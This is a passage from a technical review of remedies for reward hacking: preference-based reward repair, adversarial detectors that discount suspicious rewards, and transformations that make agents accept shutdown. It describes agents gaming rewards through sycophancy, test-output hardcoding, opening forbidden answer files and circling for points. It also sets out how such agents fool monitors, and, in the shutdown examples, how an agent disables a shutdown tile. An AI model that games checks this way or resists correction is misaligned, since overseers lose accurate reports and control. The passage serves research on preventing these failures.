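to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted additions sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). For a long run with γ below 1, the first part vanishes. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best.

Suppose the centre of Gupta and colleagues' grid has a potential of 50 and every other square has 0. With γ close to 1, the agent gains about 50 when it enters the centre and loses 50 when it leaves, so circling earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying the reward by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

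However, the theorem holds even when the original reward is wrong, so if circling is optimal under a flawed proxy, it remains optimal after any addition of this form. For a language model that writes one response and stops, the end of the episode has a potential of zero, and the addition reduces to −Φ(x), a constant for each prompt. This is the constant C(x) that comparisons between responses cannot determine.

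A repair therefore has to add something that can change the best policy, so it can also introduce new errors. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe agents that optimise an added exploration bonus at the expense of the task in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built their method for rewards that people write by hand. It keeps the proxy fixed and adds a correction g:

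r̃(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

A neural network computes g for each transition, which consists of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. The agent trains on the current rewritten reward.
2. The researchers record runs by the trained agent and by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
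3. A judge compares the agent's runs with the reference policy's runs and picks the better one in each pair.
4. The researchers fit g afresh to all the comparisons so far.

The comparison with a reference policy matters because an agent that has found an exploit tends to use it in every run, so comparing those runs with one another would show little about whether the exploit is bad.

The correction minimises a loss with three terms,

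L_pref + λ₁L₊ + λ₂L₋.

Let g(τ) be the total correction to a run τ.

- L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the total rewritten reward of each run. It is low when the rewritten reward predicts the judge's choices.
- L₊ covers the pairs that the original proxy ranked as the judge did. It averages g(τ)² for both runs, which discourages changes where the proxy was already right.
- L₋ covers the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It averages g(τ)² for the preferred run only, so lowering the rejected run costs nothing while raising the preferred one does.

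Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that overrate something, so the loss initially favours lowering scores. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the proxy and the judge agree on more pairs, so L_pref gradually dominates and can also raise the scores of underrated behaviour.

### An agent that circles for points

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a racing agent that loops through checkpoints and never finishes. To see how the loss handles such a case, suppose a course has five checkpoints. The proxy gives 1 point every time the agent passes a checkpoint, although the designer meant each checkpoint to count only once. It also gives 10 points for finishing and up to 3 for speed. A circling agent makes 40 checkpoint passes, 35 of them repeats. The reference policy drives slowly but finishes.

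| Run | Proxy reward | True reward | Slow finish raised by 28 | Circling lowered by 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 40 | 5 | 40 | 12 |
| Slow finish | 15 | 15 | 43 | 15 |
| Fast finish, not yet tried | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The judge prefers the slow finish, but the proxy scores circling 25 points higher, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the judge's choice a probability of about one in 72 billion. For the model to give that choice a 95% probability, the slow finish must lead by 3 points, so the correction has to shift the gap by 28 points.

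L_pref is equally low whether the correction raises the reward for the slow finish or lowers the reward for circling, but the resulting policies differ. Raising the reward for the slow finish makes imitating the slow driver the best policy, while lowering the reward for circling by 0.8 points for each repeated checkpoint favours the fast finish, which nobody has demonstrated or judged. L₋ penalises any change to the reward for the slow finish, so it selects the second correction.

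L₊ helps to place the correction on the right transitions. Suppose the judge also prefers a run that passes four checkpoints once each to a run that passes two. The proxy ranks the two runs the same way, so L₊ keeps the correction to both near zero. The correction can then lower the reward for repeated passes, but can only slightly lower it for first passes.

One comparison can be enough to correct a proxy that overrates a single option and otherwise ranks the best one highest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove this for a one-step task in which the reference policy beats the overrated option. With the same update but random pairs of options, it would take n/2 comparisons on average to find the error among n options, or 50 for 100 options.

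### Results on four benchmarks

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with known flaws in their proxies.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment first | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
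| Traffic | Rewards average speed | Block the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Stay at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program, rather than people, generated each preference from the true reward, with the random noise that the Bradley-Terry model implies. The counts are large because every recorded run of the agent is compared with every recorded run of the reference policy, so 79 runs of each yield 6,241 pairs. At a minute per pair, one person would need 104 hours to label a single round of the pandemic task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this many expert labels would be prohibitively expensive.

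They compared repair with five alternatives. One trains on the original proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They chose this penalty from those in *Correlated Proxies* by the true reward it achieved. Two others learn a new reward entirely from preferences, with and without such a penalty. The last two use residual reward models, again with and without the penalty. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to a fixed reward, but fits it with the standard preference loss and collects comparisons between runs of the agent's own policy.

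After two updates, repair did much better than every alternative except in the traffic task, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. The main results average three training runs per task. With nine runs, repair was significantly better than every other preference-based method at some point in each task except traffic, and none of those methods significantly beat it after the first round.

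The tomato task shows why the alternatives failed. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch gave points for standing on a tomato square, because the judge had always preferred runs that visited more of these squares. The agent therefore stayed on one square, which is the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues describe. Under the residual method, the agent kept going to the sprinkler. The judge preferred those runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward along that route and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

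Repair with the standard loss also failed, as expected from the racing example. The reference policy watered only three tomatoes. The correction raised the reward for that policy's route, and the agent copied that route. Adding the new loss to the residual method closed the gap only in the traffic task, so the new loss was not enough by itself.

Repair can also work when the proxy's reward is too low in some places. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also made the proxy penalise visits to some of the tomatoes, repair still came close to the best possible result but needed more comparisons. Repair failed when the proxy was a randomly initialised network. The method depends on the proxy being right about most things, and the researchers recommend learning a reward from scratch when no such proxy is available.

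### What a repair depends on

A good reference policy may not exist, but the quality of the reference policy hardly mattered in the experiments. A randomly initialised policy worked almost as well as the realistic ones, because the reference policy's role is to contrast with the agent's exploit.

The quality of the reference matters more for the method's guarantee. If training produces the same policy in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference. This is because the judge has already compared this policy's runs with the reference's runs. The rewritten reward agrees with all those judgements and ranks the trained policy's runs highest, so the judge must have ranked them at least as high as the reference's. The argument requires a judge who makes no mistakes and who compares runs by how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour, as well as comparisons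 that cover every run the two policies can produce. Even then, the theorem doesn't ensure that training will produce the same policy twice in a row, and the guarantee is weak if the reference is a random policy.

Repair can also stop before the agent finds the best behaviour. Suppose the race has a shortcut that the designer would value at 25 points but the proxy scores at 9 because it skips checkpoints. Once the agent has learned the fast finish, the judge prefers it to the slow one, the proxy ranks them the same way, and no comparison reveals the shortcut. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a variant that sometimes compares the two policies about which the data leave the most uncertainty. If the total reward is a weighted sum of known features, the variant's accumulated shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only double it.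 But the variant is computationally intractable for large tasks, and the benchmark results come from the version without this exploration.

A more serious limitation is that the judge has to notice the error. The simulated judge used the true reward, so it could tell that the tomatoes at the sprinkler were dry. A person who saw only what the agent saw would think they were watered and approve. A pair on which the judge and the proxy make the same mistake counts as agreement, so L₊ would keep the correction near zero where the reward needs correcting.

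Random mistakes do less harm. In the tomato task, slightly increasing the noise made no difference, but performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise setting. Doubling it reduces the accuracy of a judgement that is right 90% of the time to 75%.

Each repair also follows a failure, because the agent has to use an exploit before a judge can reject it. A blocked on-ramp in a simulator harms nobody, but a failure with real patients could injure someone. The method therefore suits tasks that developers can simulate well, and it misses exploits that appear only outside the simulator.

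The repairs can also miss exploits that take longer to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than in the repair rounds. Performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the glucose task. They advise training the final policy for as many steps as the policies that the judge assessed, which is a form of early stopping.

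### Correcting a learned proxy

The proxy in the formula for r̃ need not be hand-written. For the fixed part of the reward, Cao and colleagues tried simple formulas, code written by GPT-5, and rewards that a network had learned from 50 demonstrations. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, its success rate stalled at 20% when they took a reward learned from demonstrations and trained it further on preferences. The success rate reached 100% when they froze the same reward and learned a separate correction. They attribute the difference to the instability of switching a network from one training objective to another.

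The robot arm did slightly worse with rewards learned from demonstrations than with rewards from the other two sources, but still better than with preferences alone. A program again supplied the preferences. These rewards also led the robot roughly towards its goal, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this is why the residual method worked on these tasks but failed on their own benchmarks.

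Cao and colleagues' method can only fix errors up to a certain size. They rescale the fixed reward to a standard deviation of 1 and restrict the correction to between −1 and 1. Suppose an exploit scores five standard deviations above an average action. The correction can lower the exploit's reward by at most 1 and raise the average action's by at most 1, so the exploit would keep a lead of at least three.

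For a language model's reward model, adding a correction to the score has advantages over applying a nonlinear function to the score. The correction can change the order of responses. The reward model's arbitrary zero point also does not affect it, provided that judges compare responses to the same prompt.

But the choice of reference policy becomes more important. In the crashing-program example, the policy trained at β = 0.05 almost always apologises, while the reference policy gives the hint 60% of the time and the explanation 30%. Suppose the judge always picks the more helpful reply. The apology loses to the explanation, which exposes the proxy's error, but it beats the hint, as the proxy predicts. A correction to the apology of between −2 and −3 points would satisfy both judgements. However, the comparisons with the hint count as agreement, so L₊ pulls the apology's correction back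 towards zero until the weight on L₊ has shrunk.

A random reference policy would be useless here because it would write gibberish, which both the judge and the reward model would always rank below the apology. A reference policy that usually gave the explanation would expose the error in almost every comparison, but developers who had such a policy would need the repair less.

The choice of judges also limits the correction, because new comparisons from people similar to the original judges will repeat any bias they share, such as a preference for responses that agree with them. The new comparisons do cover responses that training has made common and that the original data barely included, but retraining the whole reward model on them would add the same coverage.

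## Letting a second model discount suspicious rewards

Preference-based repair lowers an exploit's reward only after a judge has seen the exploit and rejected it. Beigi and colleagues give the search to a language model instead. In their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, a model called the Hacker learns to write responses that the reward model overrates, while a detector called the Auditor learns to recognise them. The agent then trains on

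r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ,

where A is the detector's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and the power γ sets how steeply doubt cuts the reward.

Suppose a genuine response scores 3 with an estimate of 0.9, and an exploit scores 8 with an estimate of 0.1. At γ = 1, their rewards are 2.7 and 0.8, so the genuine response gets the higher reward despite its lower raw score. At γ = 2, the rewards are 2.43 and 0.08.

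A higher power leaves more room for mistakes by the detector. The exploit would win if its estimate rose above 0.34 at γ = 1, 0.55 at γ = 2, or 0.65 at γ = 3. But a higher power also removes more reward from good responses that the detector is unsure about. A genuine response with an estimate of 0.5 keeps a quarter of its reward at γ = 2 and an eighth at γ = 3.

### Training the detector

The score alone cannot separate good answers from successful exploits. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all high-scoring, and the reward model's average scores for the two groups were 0.91 and 0.89. The detector therefore uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers that its last layer condenses into one score. Its average estimate was 0.82 for the genuine responses and 0.19 for the exploits. GPT-4, which was given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

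The Hacker and the detector train in alternation against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is rewarded for a high score and penalised when the detector recognises its output as an exploit. A KL penalty keeps its text plausible. The detector trains on the Hacker's recent outputs and on a store of older exploits that it still misses, so that it doesn't forget old exploits while learning new ones. If either model becomes too strong for the other, the weaker one has little to learn from. After a warm-up period, the detector therefore trains only when it has been missing recent exploits.

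Not everything the Hacker writes is an exploit, so the detector needs a way to choose its examples. For genuine examples, Beigi and colleagues use responses that labellers preferred, and check them against a measure of correctness for the task. To find exploits, they compare each of the Hacker's outputs with the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, using two numbers:

- The excess G is how far the output outscores the preferred response, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses.
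- The alignment C compares two directions in the space of activations, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's output. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 when the directions match.

An output becomes a training example of an exploit when (1 − C) · G is large, where C is its alignment and G is its excess. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response scores 2, and two of the Hacker's outputs score 4 each, giving both an excess of 2. If the first has an alignment of 0.9 and the second 0.1, their totals are 0.2 and 1.8, so the method adds only the second to the exploits. The rule would also select a response that was truly better in a way the labelled pair didn't illustrate, so the detector can learn to classify unfamiliar kinds of quality as exploits.

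### Where the scores have their zero

Multiplying by a number below 1 lowers a positive score but raises a negative one, and the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The table shows how adding a constant to both scores in the example changes the discounted rewards at γ = 1.

| Constant added to both scores | Genuine response, raw | Exploit, raw | Genuine response, discounted | Exploit, discounted |
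|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| −10 | −7 | −2 | −6.3 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 103 | 108 | 92.7 | 10.8 |

The exploit wins once the constant falls below about −2.4. In the third row, the discount widens the exploit's lead from 5 points to 6.1.

Adding a constant C to the score adds C · A^γ to the discounted reward. A negative constant therefore penalises responses for looking genuine, and a positive one rewards them for it. If the constant is large and positive, the agent trains almost entirely on the detector's estimate and has a strong incentive to find responses that fool the detector. In the last row, for example, a mediocre response with an original score of 1 and an estimate of 0.95 would receive 95.95, more than the better response's 92.7.

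Beigi and colleagues don't describe a normalisation step that would set the zero. The scores they report lie between 0 and 1, and if all their scores did, the discount could never raise a reward. But mapping scores to that range doesn't remove the arbitrary constant. With a sigmoid, for example, raw scores of 3 and 8 become 0.95 and almost 1, and the discounted rewards are 0.86 and 0.10. If both raw scores are 10 lower, at −7 and −2, they become 0.0009 and 0.12. The discounted rewards are then 0.0008 and 0.012, so the exploit again gets the higher reward.

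Fu and colleagues' Preference as Reward would solve this, because it does not depend on the constant and always lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by the detector's estimate would give a response's chance of beating a reference response times its chance of being genuine.

Another way to avoid the problem is to add a penalty, as in the Hacker's own training reward, r + λ log A, where adding a constant to r changes nothing. However, this penalty doesn't grow with the score. In the example, λ would have to exceed 2.3 for the genuine response to win, or 35 if the exploit scored 80 instead of 8. Multiplication at γ = 2 would still rank the genuine response above that exploit, by 2.43 to 0.8.

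Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also subtract a multiple of a detector's score from each attempt's reward. They first standardise the scores within a group of 32 attempts, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Adding a constant to every score in the group therefore has no effect, and the same is true of the rewards because they train with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applies internal signals of reward hacking to the advantages, which are calculated from the rewards.

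### Results on three tasks

Beigi and colleagues tested their method on three known failures with three models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

- Sycophancy is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.
- Length bias is the padding of summaries. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, serves as the check on quality.
- Code gaming is writing programs that exploit visible tests, for example by storing the expected outputs. GPT-4 classifies the programs, and hidden tests measure whether they work.

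The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. InFoRM trains the reward model to filter out information irrelevant to the preference, and Adv-RM retrains it on examples on which an ensemble disagrees. The second-to-last row shows the results of retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs without a detector.

| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Code gaming (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
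|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 23.5 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| ODIN | 48.4 | 67.2 | 192 | 24.3 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| InFoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 206 | 23.9 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 23.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 24.1 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
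| Retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 23.8 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Detector | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

With the detector, sycophancy ended close to the starting model's rate, and the policy kept nearly all the helpfulness that ordinary training had added. The other two models showed the same pattern. On Llama-2-7B, sycophancy fell from 71.8% to 39.1% and code gaming from 60.8% to 21.8%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophancy fell from 66.2% to 35.1% and code gaming from 55.2% to 16.2%.

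Code gaming on Llama-3.1-8B was 38.5 points lower than with PPO, but still nearly five times as common as before reward training. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests was only 1.3 points higher than with PPO, so most of the prevented exploits seem to have been replaced by programs that fail without gaming the tests. This helps anyone relying on the test results but improves programming ability only slightly.

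Comparing the detector with retraining shows that the Hacker's examples alone account for more than half of the detector's gain on sycophancy and a little under half on code gaming. The detector's runs include a KL penalty, so PPO with that penalty is the fairer baseline. Against it, retraining on the Hacker's outputs reduces sycophancy by 10.7 points, and using the detector instead reduces it by 17.4. For code gaming, the reductions are 11.4 and 25.3 points.

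The rest may not all be due to the discount. The detector also learned from genuine examples that the researchers had checked for correctness, and they tuned its power γ. They used 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code, the values that gave the best task performance in their tests.

Other settings mattered less. Beigi and colleagues varied the adversarial stage on Llama-3.1-8B, including the pressure on the Hacker to avoid detection, the size of the store of old exploits and the length of the warm-up. Sycophancy stayed between 34.9% and 43.0%, and code gaming between 17.5% and 29.6%. More pressure to avoid detection lowered both rates slightly but reduced helpfulness from 78.6 to 73.9. The detector's training objective mattered more. It combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive term that groups exploits separately from genuine responses. Without the contrastive term,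 code gaming rose to 26.2%.

### Exploits and detectors on new tasks

A method that finds errors automatically would be most useful if it also caught kinds of exploits it had not been trained on. An earlier version of the paper tested this on Llama-2-7B and reported slightly different figures from the current version.

Training the Hacker on one exploit made it more prone to the other. Training only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%.

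Detection transferred less evenly between tasks. The researchers measured it by the chance that the detector gives a random genuine response a higher estimate than a random exploit, so guessing would score 0.5. Each detector scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on the task it was trained on. The detector trained on sycophancy scored 0.77 on length bias but only 0.58 on code gaming. The one trained on code gaming scored 0.62 on sycophancy and 0.59 on length bias.

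The next table shows what happened when they trained agents with these detectors.

| Failure measured | PPO, no detector | PPO with KL penalty, no detector | Sycophancy detector | Length detector | Code detector | Detector for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 72.4 | 58.3 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 54.8 | 39.2 |
| Length (tokens) | 347 | 268 | 178 | 162 | 246 | 165 |
| Code gaming (%) | 61.3 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 51.6 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

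Beigi and colleagues compare the detectors with plain PPO and conclude that even the transfer between conversation and code is meaningful. Most of that transfer disappears when the detectors are compared with the KL penalty alone. The sycophancy detector leaves code gaming at 48.2%, against 48.5% with no detector, and the length detector does slightly worse than having no detector. The transfer between sycophancy and length bias is far larger than the KL penalty could explain. Those two exploits also produce similar activations in the reward model, while code gaming forms a separate cluster.

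Transfer can be strong when the exploit stays the same and only the task changes. Fel and colleagues trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle with a forbidden file that contained the answer. After ordinary training, the model opened the file every time, and it opened a similar file in 99% of chess puzzles, up from 30% before training. When the researchers penalised internal signs of the forbidden action during the arithmetic training, the model opened the chess file at most 0.4% of the time. It also solved between 48% and 71% of the chess puzzles honestly, up from 26%. The experiment used a program rather than a learned reward to check the answers, but the penalty would work the same way with either.

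### An agent that keeps learning

The detector stops changing once the agent starts training. The agent can then raise its reward by finding responses that score well and that the detector also rates highly, and some of these may be exploits unlike any in the detector's training data. Even with the kinds of exploit it was trained on, the detector ranks an exploit above a genuine response in about one pair in five.

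Beigi and colleagues reply that the detector has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, so the agent's ordinary training should be a milder test. One of their ablations partly supports this. When they trained the Hacker on the discounted reward, which the agent maximises, the share of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44 because that reward also favours good answers. That is still a large share, although the detector was still being trained in that experiment.

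The design does block one way for the agent to evade detection. Training changes the agent's activations even if its text stays the same, so a detector that reads them may fail. The Auditor instead reads the activations of a frozen reward model, so the same text always receives the same estimate, and the agent can raise that estimate only by writing something different.

An agent may be able to fool a detector just by changing the text it writes. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained chat models to give less harmful answers. The only reward was a harmfulness score from a frozen copy of the original model. Harmful answers almost disappeared, but with longer training the models wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless. A detector that only discounts another reward gives the agent less incentive to find such text, unless a large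 positive constant in the score lets the detector's estimate dominate.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report the most encouraging result for a frozen detector. They prepared the detector on a coding model that did not yet hack its tests, using examples written by another language model. During reinforcement learning, they reduced the reward for passages the detector flagged and withheld the reward for passing tests from heavily flagged responses. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the detector still recognised nearly all of a set of known exploits afterwards. A simpler linear detector suppressed hacking equally well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu leave open whether either detector would keep working through much longer training. The result may not carry over to other detectors, because Wong,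 Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it holds up during training.

### Known answers and known failures

Beigi and colleagues checked their genuine examples for correctness to make the method less circular. Without this check, the detector would have learned to treat flattery as genuine wherever labellers had preferred a flattering answer. But where developers can check answers, they could put the check into the reward itself, and they need learned rewards most where they can't check answers.

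Without the check, a shared bias could also make the selection rule miss exploits. The rule selects outputs that move away from the direction from rejected to preferred responses. If labellers usually preferred agreement, that direction would point towards agreement. A sycophantic output would have a high alignment and a low total, so the method would not count it as an exploit. Beigi and colleagues criticise ensembles for sharing the biases of their training data, but a detector trained only on unchecked preferences would have much the same weakness.

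The tests also covered only failures that researchers already knew about. The Hacker can find others, but the results cover only sycophancy, length and code gaming, so they can't show whether the agent learned an exploit that nobody measured. The researchers even matched the detector's size to the failure, using 25 million parameters for length bias, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming. A single detector trained on all three came within a few points of the specialised ones, which suggests that developers don't need a separate detector for each known failure. The closest test to an unknown failure was the transfer from conversation to code, where the detectors did little better than guessing.

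## Rewriting the reward so that the agent accepts later corrections

A detector can miss an exploit that nobody anticipated. Developers who discover one later have to shut the agent down or change its goal, and an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to stop them. Hudson's corrigibility transformation relies on people to notice errors in the reward, and aims to remove the agent's reason to resist correction.

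Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose a robot earns 32 for reaching a target, and each move after the first takes 5% off that value. The direct route takes ten moves and is worth 20.2, but it crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal nine times in ten. A detour of 14 moves passes a button that disables the tile, and is worth 16.4. If the robot has to obey the signal, it reaches the target by the direct route only one time in ten, which reduces that route's average value to 2.0. The robot therefore takes the detour and disables the tile.

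A fixed reward for shutting down can change this, but only if it is the right size. If it is less than about 16, the robot still does better by taking the detour. If it is more than 20.2, the robot gains more from shutting down than from reaching the target, so it has a reason to seek out the signal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves general versions of both results and warns that an agent with too large a reward for shutting down might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the button.

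### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed calculating the payment from the agent's own expectations. In the motivating scenario, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity, and the AI could respond by seizing the detonator. For every outcome in which the detonation happens, Armstrong replaces the AI's utility u with

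u − (average u if it happens) + (average u if it does not).

The AI then expects the same utility either way, and nobody has to understand u to make the change. In the robot example, shutdown is worth 0 and the direct route is worth 20.2 if uninterrupted, so the correction adds 20.2 whenever the signal stops the robot. The direct route is now worth 20.2 with or without a signal, so the robot takes it.

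Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this for a shutdown button. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but until then it acts exactly as if nobody ever will. This causes two problems.

Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

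The other problem is that the agent won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. If it writes the software for construction machinery, for example, the correction would compensate it for any loss that disobedient machinery caused after a shutdown.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) add the correction once, when one reward replaces another. It equals the value the agent expected under the old reward minus the value it now expects under the new one. In their example, a robot at a concert hands out adults-only wristbands and later earns reward for serving drinks to anyone who wears one. A robot that maximises the sum of both rewards gives everybody a wristband, which earns it 0.99 on average instead of 0.50. With the correction, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. But the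 arrangement isn't stable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson also bases the reward on what would happen without a shutdown, but first gives the agent a real way to refuse one. With each action, the agent chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives, and there is no penalty for rejecting. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a less technical account of the method, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

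Let Q(s, a, reject) be the total reward that the agent can expect under its original goal if it takes action a in situation s, rejects any update and continues to pursue that goal. The rewritten reward is

r̃(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ · i,

where i is 1 if the agent chooses to accept updates and 0 if it chooses to reject them, and δ is a small positive bonus. The agent maximises only the reward for its current action. This doesn't make its behaviour short-sighted, because Q already includes the later rewards.

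The table treats each of the robot's routes as a single action and sets δ to 1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Rewritten reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| Detour to the button, reject | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 16.4 | 17.4 |

With the rewritten reward, the robot still takes the direct route, but it now obeys the signal instead of ignoring it. Disabling the tile gains it nothing, because Q is already calculated as if no signal will stop the robot, and the detour still adds four moves. The robot also has no reason to cause a shutdown, since it receives the bonus for choosing to accept, whether or not a signal arrives. The size of δ doesn't affect the choice of route, because the bonus is the same on both.

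The coin trick fails too. If the agent rejects every shutdown, it carries on even when the arm presses the button on tails, and still gets 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, minus the reward lost in building it.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions in every situation would be the same if updates had no effect. This applies only to updates through channels the developers have designated, so the agent can still resist a stranger who tries to reprogram it. The main theorem covers any goal that doesn't itself place value on preventing updates. It states that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

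The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. People can therefore interrupt the action halfway without giving the agent a reason to object, and tampering with the reward would come too late to benefit the agent.

Hudson also lets the agent reject updates on behalf of any agents it creates. When the agent calculates Q, an obedient successor is then no less useful to it than a disobedient one. The recursive version also subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that lacks the same property, which is larger than the greatest difference in value between any two actions. This would make the builder of the construction machinery write obedient software, but the penalty requires a list of the actions that create disobedient agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests that the list start with training neural networks on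 goals that aren't corrigible.

### Two grid worlds

Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate Q exactly, so Hudson trains a second output of the agent's network, the critic, to predict it. When no signal arrives, accepting and rejecting have the same outcome, so the critic can learn about one from the other. The critic also needs examples of what follows a rejected signal, so during training Hudson sometimes randomises whether an accepted update takes effect.

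The first experiment resembles the robot example. An agent had to cross two tiles, each of which shut it down 90% of the time unless it had pressed that tile's button. Only one tile was a designated channel, and the agent could refuse its signal. The agent was meant to disable the other tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one. Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, with rewards of 2 or 128 for accepting a shutdown, and with an agent that had no option to refuse. The table shows the results of 64 training runs when both tiles were active.

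| Training | Disabled the designated tile (%) | Refused its signal (%) | Accepted shutdown (%) | Reached the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 | 87.5 |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 | 85.9 |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 10.9 | 75.0 | 9.4 | 85.9 |
| No option to refuse | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| Transformation | 3.1 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 10.9 |

The tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, so the transformed agents accepted nearly every signal. The agents that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile, as the robot did. When the designated tile was already off, the transformed agents reached the target in every run.

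The reward of 128 did poorly for a different reason: the agents hadn't learned what it favoured. Reaching the target earned at most 32, so an agent that maximised its reward would have sought out the shutdown signal, but these agents refused it. All the agents had started with 512 scripted episodes in which they rejected shutdown, and then had only 1,024 episodes of their own. The transformed reward adds its bonus every time the agent chooses to accept, even if no signal comes, which probably makes it easier to learn. The experiment therefore partly compares how quickly the agents learned.

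In the second experiment, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it triggered a signal 90% of the time. Accepting the signal replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The agent was supposed to ignore the supervision when choosing fruit, but accept the update when the signal came. The table shows how often agents accepted an update within 32 steps, at three densities of fruit.

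| Training | 60% of tiles (%) | 40% of tiles (%) | 20% of tiles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| No option to refuse | 30.0 | 47.9 | 64.5 |
| Reward of 64 for updating | 96.4 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Transformation | 97.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 |

The agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. At the highest density they picked 0.33 supervised fruit on average, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. Where fruit was plentiful, the large reward did nearly as well as the transformation, but agents with the large reward often ignored a ripe fruit beside them and went looking for a supervised one.

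### Accepting a monitor

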